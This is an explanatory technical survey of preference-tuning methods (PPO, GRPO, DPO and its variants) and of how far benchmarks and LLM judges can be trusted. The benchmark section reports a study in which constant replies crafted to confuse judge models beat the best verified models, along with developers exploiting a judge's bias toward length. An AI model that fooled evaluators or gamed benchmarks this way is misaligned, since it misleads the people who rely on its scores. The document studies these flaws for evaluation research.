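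When a token's probability moves outside the permitted range, clipping in PPO and GRPO can stop the model from learning from that token, which in reasoning tasks may be a rare but important step. Later algorithms change the clipping. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO limits each token's weight but keeps every token in the update.

These differences matter to open developers partly because of memory. PPO holds four models, and the two being trained also need space for gradients and optimiser state. GRPO needs the policy and the reference model, plus a reward model if no automatic check supplies the score. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) estimates about 280 gigabytes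 for PPO and 140 for either GRPO or DPO, not counting any reward model for GRPO. DPO developers can save more by computing and storing the reference model's probabilities, then removing that model from memory before training starts. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the RLHF objective and rearranges it until the reward model disappears. The derivation has four steps.

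**Find the best policy for a given reward.** For any fixed scores R, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) over every possible answer. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_best). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π_best, so no other policy does as well.

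In the example with two possible answers, the reference model gives B a probability of 33%. The best policy raises this to 53% when β is 1 and to 99.9% when β is 0.1.

**Express the reward through the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

R(y) = β log(π_best(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

An answer's score is therefore β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is under the best policy than under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt. Nobody can compute that term for a real model because it requires a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens.

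**Substitute into Bradley–Terry.** The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Both contain β log Z, so it cancels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β log(π_best(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π_best(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

In the small example, with β at 1, the log-ratios are 0.46 for B and −0.34 for A. They differ by 0.8, the same as the difference between the original scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

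**Train the policy as if it were the reward model.** Replace π_best with the policy in training, and write Δ_c for the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start, log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen). Write Δ_r for the same change in the rejected answer. The reward-model loss becomes:

DPO loss = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r))

This loss is easy to compute. The program feeds both answers through the policy and the reference model, adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens, and compares the totals. It generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution still allows any pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express. They suggest that developers who have the pairs but not the SFT model that generated the answers first train a reference model on the chosen answers.

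The derivation links the best possible policy under RLHF with the best possible policy under DPO, but it does not guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will reach either. Each pair covers only two answers, and the loss has no term for any other answer.

### A worked example

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so even a likely answer has a large negative total. Suppose the chosen answer starts at −42 and the rejected one at −50, with β set to 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so neither log-probability has changed and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693.

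After some training, the chosen answer has risen to −40 and the rejected one has fallen to −55. The changes are +2 and −5, which differ by 7. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.7, and the loss falls to about 0.403. But a second outcome produces the same figure:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Δ_c | Δ_r | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First outcome | −40 | −55 | +2 | −5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
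| Second outcome | −45 | −60 | −3 | −10 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

In the first outcome, the chosen answer has become about seven times as likely as before. In the second, it has become about one-twentieth as likely, but the loss is no higher because the rejected answer's probability has fallen further.

The chosen answer can become less likely even though each DPO update pushes it up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so if the two answers share much of their wording or meaning, lowering one tends to lower the other. The update also has a weight, β × σ(−margin), which is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. In the example, it drops from 0.05 at the start to 0.033 at a margin of 0.7. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting, but the weight applies equally to both pushes, so it doesn't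 favor raising the chosen answer.

### Likelihood displacement

The loss can fall even as the chosen answers become less likely on average. Several groups had seen this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test prompts, so it isn't confined to the pairs a model has trained on.

Any probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose goes to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, an explanation of the moon landing can lose probability to rewordings of itself without harm.

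One experiment tested where the lost probability goes by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B, a small Ai2 model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, though some of the lost probability went to other spellings of "Yes". Displacement also occurred in further tests on models that had skipped SFT, so it doesn't require the long answers, large datasets or SFT stage that earlier explanations had blamed.

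Razin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model represents words. Each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. When "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction cancels most of their shared negative meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and words whose vectors point that way gain probability, even if one of them is "Yes".

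For longer answers, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_c be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected answer. Then:

CHES = H_c · H_r − H_c · H_c

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high CHES score means the model represents the two answers in similar ways. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback's pairs by this score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of words that differed between the two answers did not predict the outcome.

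The most serious result came from safety training. Researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The starting models already refused most unsafe requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, but this also lowered the probability of the preferred one and shifted probability to answers that complied.

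Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model directly for the chosen answer, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The experiments used small models from 2024, a narrow task, and pairs that were unusually alike. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO had worked well.

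*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. It suggests that this happens because such problems have only a few correct answers. If a correct solution loses probability, most of the alternatives that could gain it are wrong.

Other researchers explain displacement without relying on similar answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one argument based on the KL divergence. As training moves a model away from its reference, the average log-probability it assigns to the reference model's own answers has to fall. Developers often train the SFT model on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers typical of the reference model, so their log-probability should fall too. Razin and colleagues could make chosen answers more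 likely by selecting dissimilar pairs, so the analysis goes too far in concluding that the decline is inevitable.

Ren and Sutherland give another account, which they call the *squeezing effect*. When training keeps lowering the probability of a rejected answer that is already unlikely, the freed probability goes mostly to whatever was already most likely, and nearly everything else becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this effect in Pythia-410M, a very small open model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Chosen and rejected answers both became less likely while the gap between them grew, and the answers that started out least likely fell disproportionately.

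Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, traced the problem to how the DPO loss is derived. They proved that the same loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer to at most 37% of their starting values if some answer outside the dataset scores at least as high. The data has only two answers per prompt, so such an answer almost always exists. The DPO loss alone therefore doesn't prevent this drop, though not every run will necessarily show it.

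Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with another measure of distance. In practice, it divides β by π(y)/π_ref(y) for each answer, so the restraint tightens as an answer becomes less likely. In the worked example, with the chosen answer's probability unchanged, the rejected answer's log-probability would have to fall by 7 under DPO to bring the loss to 0.403, but only by about 1.5 under SquaredPO. The pressure on both answers would also ease much sooner under SquaredPO. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that had become less likely after the first pass through the data, 99.63% continued to become less likely under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. On standard chat benchmarks, SquaredPO was competitive with DPO, so stopping the displacement did not clearly improve quality there.

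The simplest common remedy is still to add an SFT term. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term, the decline in the probability of chosen answers largely disappeared, although the experiments did not include a version without the term for comparison. Lambert thinks nobody knows the practical effect of displacement well, and that displacement may be one reason methods that generate new answers during training can do better than DPO. In RLHF, an answer that gains probability soon appears in the policy's samples, where the reward model can give it a low score.

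### What the variants of DPO change

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. Six of the best known appear below. In the formulas, n_c and n_r are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and Δ_c and Δ_r are the changes in log-probability defined above.

| Method | What it changes | Problem it addresses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised DPO | Divides each change by the answer's length | Long answers count for more | −log σ(βΔ_c/n_c − βΔ_r/n_r) |
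| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | DPO keeps widening the gap without limit | (Δ_c − Δ_r − 1/(2β))² |
| KTO | Uses single answers labelled good or bad | Pairs are harder to collect | Good: λ_g(1 − σ(β(Δ − z))); bad: λ_b(1 − σ(β(z − Δ))) |
| ORPO | Adds a preference term to SFT and drops the reference model | Separate training stages and an extra model in memory | −log π(chosen)/n_c − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)) |
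| SimPO | Scores answers by average log-probability, with no reference model | The DPO score differs from what the model uses when it writes | −log σ(β log π(chosen)/n_c − β log π(rejected)/n_r − γ) |
| APO-zero | Gives each answer its own target direction | Chosen answers can become less likely | −σ(βΔ_c) + σ(βΔ_r) |

**Length-normalised DPO** divides each answer's Δ by the number of tokens in the answer. Δ is a sum over tokens, so if every token's log-probability changes by 0.05, a 100-token answer contributes 5 and a 20-token answer only 1. After the division, both contribute 0.05. Developers then need a larger β because the values are smaller. Ai2 tried both this method and SimPO for Tülu 3, and chose length-normalised DPO.

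**IPO**, or identity preference optimization, sets a target for the gap. Most pairs have only one label, so the data imply that the chosen answer would win every time, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap indefinitely. With β at 0.1, IPO's target is 5. The gap of 7 in the worked example exceeds that target, so training would shrink it. Lambert lists IPO among the methods that guard against noisy labels. IPO does not prevent displacement, because its loss depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues observed the same problem with it.

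**KTO** needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose research showed that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO, the reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, and a good answer's log-probability has to rise by more than z to count as a gain. Developers can adjust the weights λ_g and λ_b to compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other.

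**ORPO**, or odds ratio preference optimization, combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage. The first part of its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second part, weighted by a constant λ, compares the odds of the two answers, p/(1 − p), where p is an answer's typical probability per token. Lambert regards ORPO as more inspired by DPO than derived from it.

**SimPO**, or simple preference optimization, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy. DPO instead scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since the start of training, so its loss can be low even when the rejected answer is still more likely than the chosen one. SimPO also trains the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a margin γ. It saves memory by not using a reference model, but this also removes the explicit limit on how far the policy moves.

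**APO**, or anchored preference optimization, has two main forms. APO-zero, the one in the table, separately raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. DPO scores the two outcomes of the worked example identically, but APO-zero gives them losses of −0.172 and −0.157, with the lower loss going to the outcome in which the chosen answer became more likely. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. It is meant for policies that already write better answers than the chosen ones in the dataset, since imitating those answers would make the policy worse.

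Each variant addresses a real weakness in the DPO loss, but the improvements have been hard to confirm. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat the original DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. Lambert likewise considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data, and advises people experimenting with preference tuning to change the data before changing the loss.

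## How is success measured, and can the measures be trusted?

A developer who changes the training data or the loss has to find out whether the new model is any better. Open developers rely on four kinds of evidence: how often a reward model picks the better answer, how often a language model prefers the new model's answers to a rival's, how people vote, and how often answers pass a check that a program can run. These are the benchmarks, or standard tests, that come up most often:

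| Benchmark | What it contains | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Whether the reward model scores the better answer higher |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones | Whether the reward model scores the right answer highest |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions | GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10 |
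| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions typical of chatbot users | GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one by OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Arena | Whatever visitors ask | Visitors' votes |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction | A program checks each instruction |
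| IFBench | Prompts with 58 newer types of instruction | A program checks each instruction |
| MATH, AIME | Competition mathematics | A program compares the final answer with the known one |
| HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench | Programming tasks | A program runs the code against tests |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | A program compares the choice with the key |

### How well reward-model accuracy predicts the result

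RLHF is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand whether a reward model is good enough. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used test. Each item is a preference pair, such as a working program and a buggy one, so random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench soon became much less useful for choosing among strong reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

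Ai2 replaced RewardBench with a harder test, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most prompts come with four answers, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished messages from real chatbot users, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them. The test covers factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, which are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On a tie, a good reward model scores every correct color above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green.

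Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on exact instructions.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether these scores predict anything useful. In the first check, the Tülu 3 SFT model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and a reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

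The benchmark predicted much less in the second check, which used reward models for training. The researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from the same Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on the same kind of preference data had raised that average to 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but all the decent ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, produced policies about as good as the DPO one. Above a fairly low threshold, a more accurate reward model made little difference to the policy.

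Some of the highest-scoring reward models did far worse than this. They came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own assistant, while the policy came from Tülu 3. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, yet training with these reward models often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped, though less sharply, when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. The researchers conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage, and they advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The evidence comes from one small policy and 17 runs, but it explains how an accurate leaderboard can still lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model.

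The cause remains uncertain. The mismatched reward models could still pick good answers from the Tülu model's samples, so the trouble may begin only once training moves the policy away from its starting point. Accuracy also records only which answer scores higher, but Malik and colleagues cite a separate finding that the spread of the scores matters too. A reward model could rank every answer correctly but give them such similar scores that PPO gets little training signal.

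### How AlpacaEval removes the advantage of length

RewardBench measures the reward model, while AlpacaEval and similar tests measure the finished assistant. For each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, the judge reads the assistant's answer and a baseline answer and gives the probability that it prefers the assistant's. The assistant's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Each comparison costs money, so tests of this kind have few questions on many subjects. Their designers also have to decide what the judge should value, as *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) points out, whereas the designers of a mathematics test do not.

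The judge favored longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) prompted GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It uses the verdicts the judge has already given and fits this formula to them:

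P(win) = σ(M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I)

M is the model's quality relative to the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the two answers' difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly extra length sways the judge for this model. The tanh function keeps its value between −1 and 1, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. After the regression is fitted, the program sets d to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction, and averages the results.

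Suppose M is −0.4, φ is 0.9 and I is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.9 × 0.76, or 0.69, so the formula predicts a win 57% of the time. Without the length term, only M remains and the predicted win rate falls to 40%, so the model was winning most of its comparisons because its answers were longer.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% for concise answers and 51.6% for detailed ones, a much narrower range. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places. The models that fell the most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues note is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Scores from before April 2024 therefore exaggerate how much preference tuning improved some open models.

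The correction for length is a statistical estimate that doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers are better because they contain more useful detail, the regression may remove some of the credit they deserve.

### What else sways a judge

Formatting also affects judges. Arena-Hard has an optional "style control" that adjusts scores for length, headings, bold type and lists. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, researchers prompted one Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write in several styles. Even with style control, its scores ranged from 61.5 for a chatty style to 75.5 for its default. Either the control doesn't remove every effect of style, or the prompts also changed the content of the answers.

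Judges also tend to favour writing like their own. Malik and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this bias, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and Wang and colleagues made the same complaint about GPT-4. This bias is a particular problem for open models because so many of them learn from GPT models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training on preference pairs that GPT-4.1 labelled and testing the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where an older GPT-4 is the judge. A higher score there may partly mean that the model has learned the style that GPT models favour. Adding judges helps only if they differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

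A deliberate cheat can do much better than a long-winded model. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered "null models" that gave the same reply to every question. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A reply crafted to confuse the judge had these results:

| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model in October 2024 |
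|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard (first version) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Because the reply was short, length control raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model from 2023, and this trick may not work on newer judges. The experiment doesn't imply that honest developers' scores are wrong, but anyone reading a leaderboard should want to see some of the answers.

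### How steady a judge is

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, at its least random setting, repeatedly compare fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard v2. Arena-Hard shows the judge each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first answer. Between identical runs, the overall score moved by only about one point, but the outcome (a win, a tie or a loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall score. For example, between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

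Even one point can matter on a crowded leaderboard. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

Yorke also removed the reasoning step and several other parts of the usual instructions for the judge, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 mini's score then fell by 4.1 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdicts became much more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs, but a judge that calls more ties is not necessarily more accurate. Separately, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge barely changed the overall score but changed 38.3% of the outcomes.

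An inconsistent judge does more harm to a preference dataset than to a ranking of two models, because each verdict in the dataset becomes a label and errors within a pair are not averaged out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 13.6% of single verdicts flipped on repetition at a more random setting. Combining repeated verdicts reduced the problem, but 28% of the questions needed 15 or more attempts to produce a reliable verdict.

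Scores from different judges are also hard to compare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers as correct or incorrect. The models' accuracy seldom varied much with the design of the test, but their leniency differed by up to 56.1 percentage points from one model to another.

Close competitors are the hardest to rank. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models, differences between the models explained only 1.9–4.2% of the variation in judged scores on three of four question sets. Human graders may not do better, since in the same research language models agreed with their own earlier judgements more often than human experts did.

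### Votes on Arena and the Leaderboard Illusion

Visitors to Arena vote between two replies without knowing which models wrote them. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Visitors can't always check a reply's facts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that visitors tend to favour replies that agree with them.

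Developers can tune a model for such voters, as became public with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on Arena's leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that people could download.

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, based on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before Llama 4's release, and that companies could choose to publish only their best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

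Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the expected result even if all the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the practice on a larger scale, but one passage of the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, while another puts it at about 50 points from 20 variants.

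LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. By LMArena's own analysis, a company that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons against an equal model. The gain would shrink as new votes came in. LMArena also noted that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

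That last point is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose among noisy scores will tend to choose one that luck has raised. New votes remove the luck, but not what the company learns about voters' tastes by testing many versions. LMArena sees that as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, and says any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle.

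The two sides also counted open models differently. LMArena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models' share of Arena's data and put it at 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open models alone and another 29.7% for open-weight models. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure, so most of this dispute is about definitions. Google and OpenAI each had about 20% of the data.

Access to the data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in an SFT mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge and so can't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that training on one kind of prompt can double a score on a test made of similar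 prompts without making the model much better in general.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several private variants. If a model collected its votes before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which addresses another complaint. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to visitors, while it officially listed only 47.

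### What automatic checks leave out

IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions on matters such as length and required keywords, as *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes. These checks aren't swayed by an answer's style, but an answer can pass all of them and still be useless.

Developers can also train for the particular constraints in the test. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench to measure this, using types of constraint that models were unlikely to have been trained on, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. In Ai2's tests, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5% on IFEval but 37.3% on IFBench, though part of the gap exists because IFBench is harder. Ai2 itself used IFEval's types of constraint in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so Olmo 3's IFEval score partly reflects that training. IFBench's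 designers admit that some of their constraints may seem contrived. RewardBench 2 has one in the same style, "Answer without the letter u".

In mathematics and coding, the greater worry is that test questions have leaked into the training data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 compared sequences of eight tokens and removed training examples that matched at least half of a test question's sequences, with exceptions for generic phrases. As a control, it then trained the base model with rewards assigned at random. Random rewards have raised other models' scores, apparently by bringing out memorised answers. Olmo 3's scores did not rise, which is good evidence against a leak. Outsiders can repeat the search for leaked questions because Olmo 3's training data are public, unlike those of Qwen and Llama.

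### How large a gap means anything

Most assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time it is tested. Ettinger and colleagues measured this variation by running each test three times on 14 models and averaging the standard deviations. They also report that testing used 10–20% of the computing budget while they were developing the 7-billion-parameter recipe, which helps explain why developers often publish scores from a single run.

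If s is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Two equally good models will differ by more than 1.96 times that amount, or about 2.8 × s, only 5% of the time. If a developer averages three runs of each model, the threshold falls to about 1.6 × s. Applying this to Ai2's figures gives:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Meaningful gap, single runs | Meaningful gap, averages of three runs |
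|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.48 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A one-point lead is therefore probably real on MMLU but could easily be chance on AlpacaEval or IFEval, which developers often use to show the benefits of preference tuning. In Ai2's three-run averages, Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 85.6 on IFEval and Qwen 3 8B scored 86.3. That 0.7-point gap is half the threshold, so the two models are effectively tied. On AlpacaEval, Qwen's lead of 49.8 to 40.9 is far too large to be chance.

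These thresholds are minimums. Three runs tend to underestimate the true spread, and some models vary more than the average. The thresholds also cover only the variation from repeating the same test on the same model. If a model passes 85% of IFEval's 541 prompts, the choice of prompts adds a standard error of about 1.5 points to an estimate of how well it follows such instructions in general. Retraining the model from a different random start would add more variation. A developer who compares two equal models on 20 benchmarks should expect about one gap to pass the threshold by chance.

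### Vibe tests and a public policy

Even a reliable difference in scores may not predict which model users would prefer. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the example of two closed models released in the same week of February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Their benchmark results were nearly the same, and people found the important differences by using the models.

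Ai2 uses human judgement alongside benchmarks, in what it calls "vibe tests". At each stage of Olmo 3's training, the team narrowed down the candidates by benchmark score, then put a set of questions to them and read the answers. For the Instruct models, Ai2 had to decide how far to discourage long answers during preference tuning. The more concise models scored lower on mathematics tests, but the testers almost always preferred them, and Ai2 chose them. At the 7-billion-parameter size, the concise model also scored better after reinforcement learning. In another case, the team found undesirable behaviour in versions of the model whose benchmark scores had barely changed.

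Vibe tests can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. But Ai2's questions are internal, and the people who read the answers want their model to succeed. An outsider can't check whether those readers would have chosen differently on another day.

Marin, a fully open project funded by the non-profit Open Athena, has a public evaluation policy that specifies the benchmarks and how to combine them. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the policy, which lets anyone audit the project's claims. Marin compares each new version of a model with related models in a tournament decided by benchmark scores, and also ranks its models against other developers' on every benchmark. A developer who follows such a policy can't quietly drop the tests on which a model did badly. Most intermediate versions of Snowball, the model Marin released in October 2026, got worse on at least some of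 the benchmarks, and the project published their history too.

Snowball's average rank among its peers was 8.13, slightly better than the 8.93 of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The policy also counts a difference between two models as statistically significant only if it is at least 4.14 ranks, so Feuer describes Snowball as level with GPT-OSS, not ahead of it. With a margin this wide, the test could miss a considerable difference between them. Marin also compares models after adjusting for the computing power used to train them. Snowball came first on that measure, but its lead over the second-placed model wasn't significant, and Feuer calls the method immature.

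A published policy still covers only selected benchmarks, so Marin added LM-Marina, an imitation of Arena in which AI agents replace visitors, to look for weaknesses that the standard tests miss.

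## Is reinforcement learning with a reward model better than training directly on pairs?

RLHF has often beaten DPO when researchers trained both from the same model on the same pairs, though sometimes by less than a point on average. Much of the gap depends on where the answers come from. When DPO uses fresh answers from the model being trained instead of a fixed dataset, it can do about as well as RLHF.

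### The case for each method

RLHF scores the policy's latest answers, so training can correct the mistakes the policy is currently making. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. As training changes the policy, its answers become less and less like those in the dataset, and the pairs provide little information about these new answers.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early RLHF run at Anthropic to show how far a policy can move from its starting model. The ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model averaged more than e^25, or about 70 billion. A 250-token answer reaches that ratio if each token becomes only 10.5% more likely, but a dataset collected before training is still unlikely to cover the answers such a policy writes.

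*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) makes the same point with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains only one pair, with the first answer preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, however the policy divides the rest. The policy could give the first answer 10% and the third 90%, although nobody has judged the third. If the reference model never writes the third answer, the KL penalty in RLHF rules this policy out.

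Real language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty is never absolute. A reward model can also score answers too highly when they are unlike those it was trained on. But, as with likelihood displacement, PPO samples such answers during training and can penalise them, while DPO never samples them.

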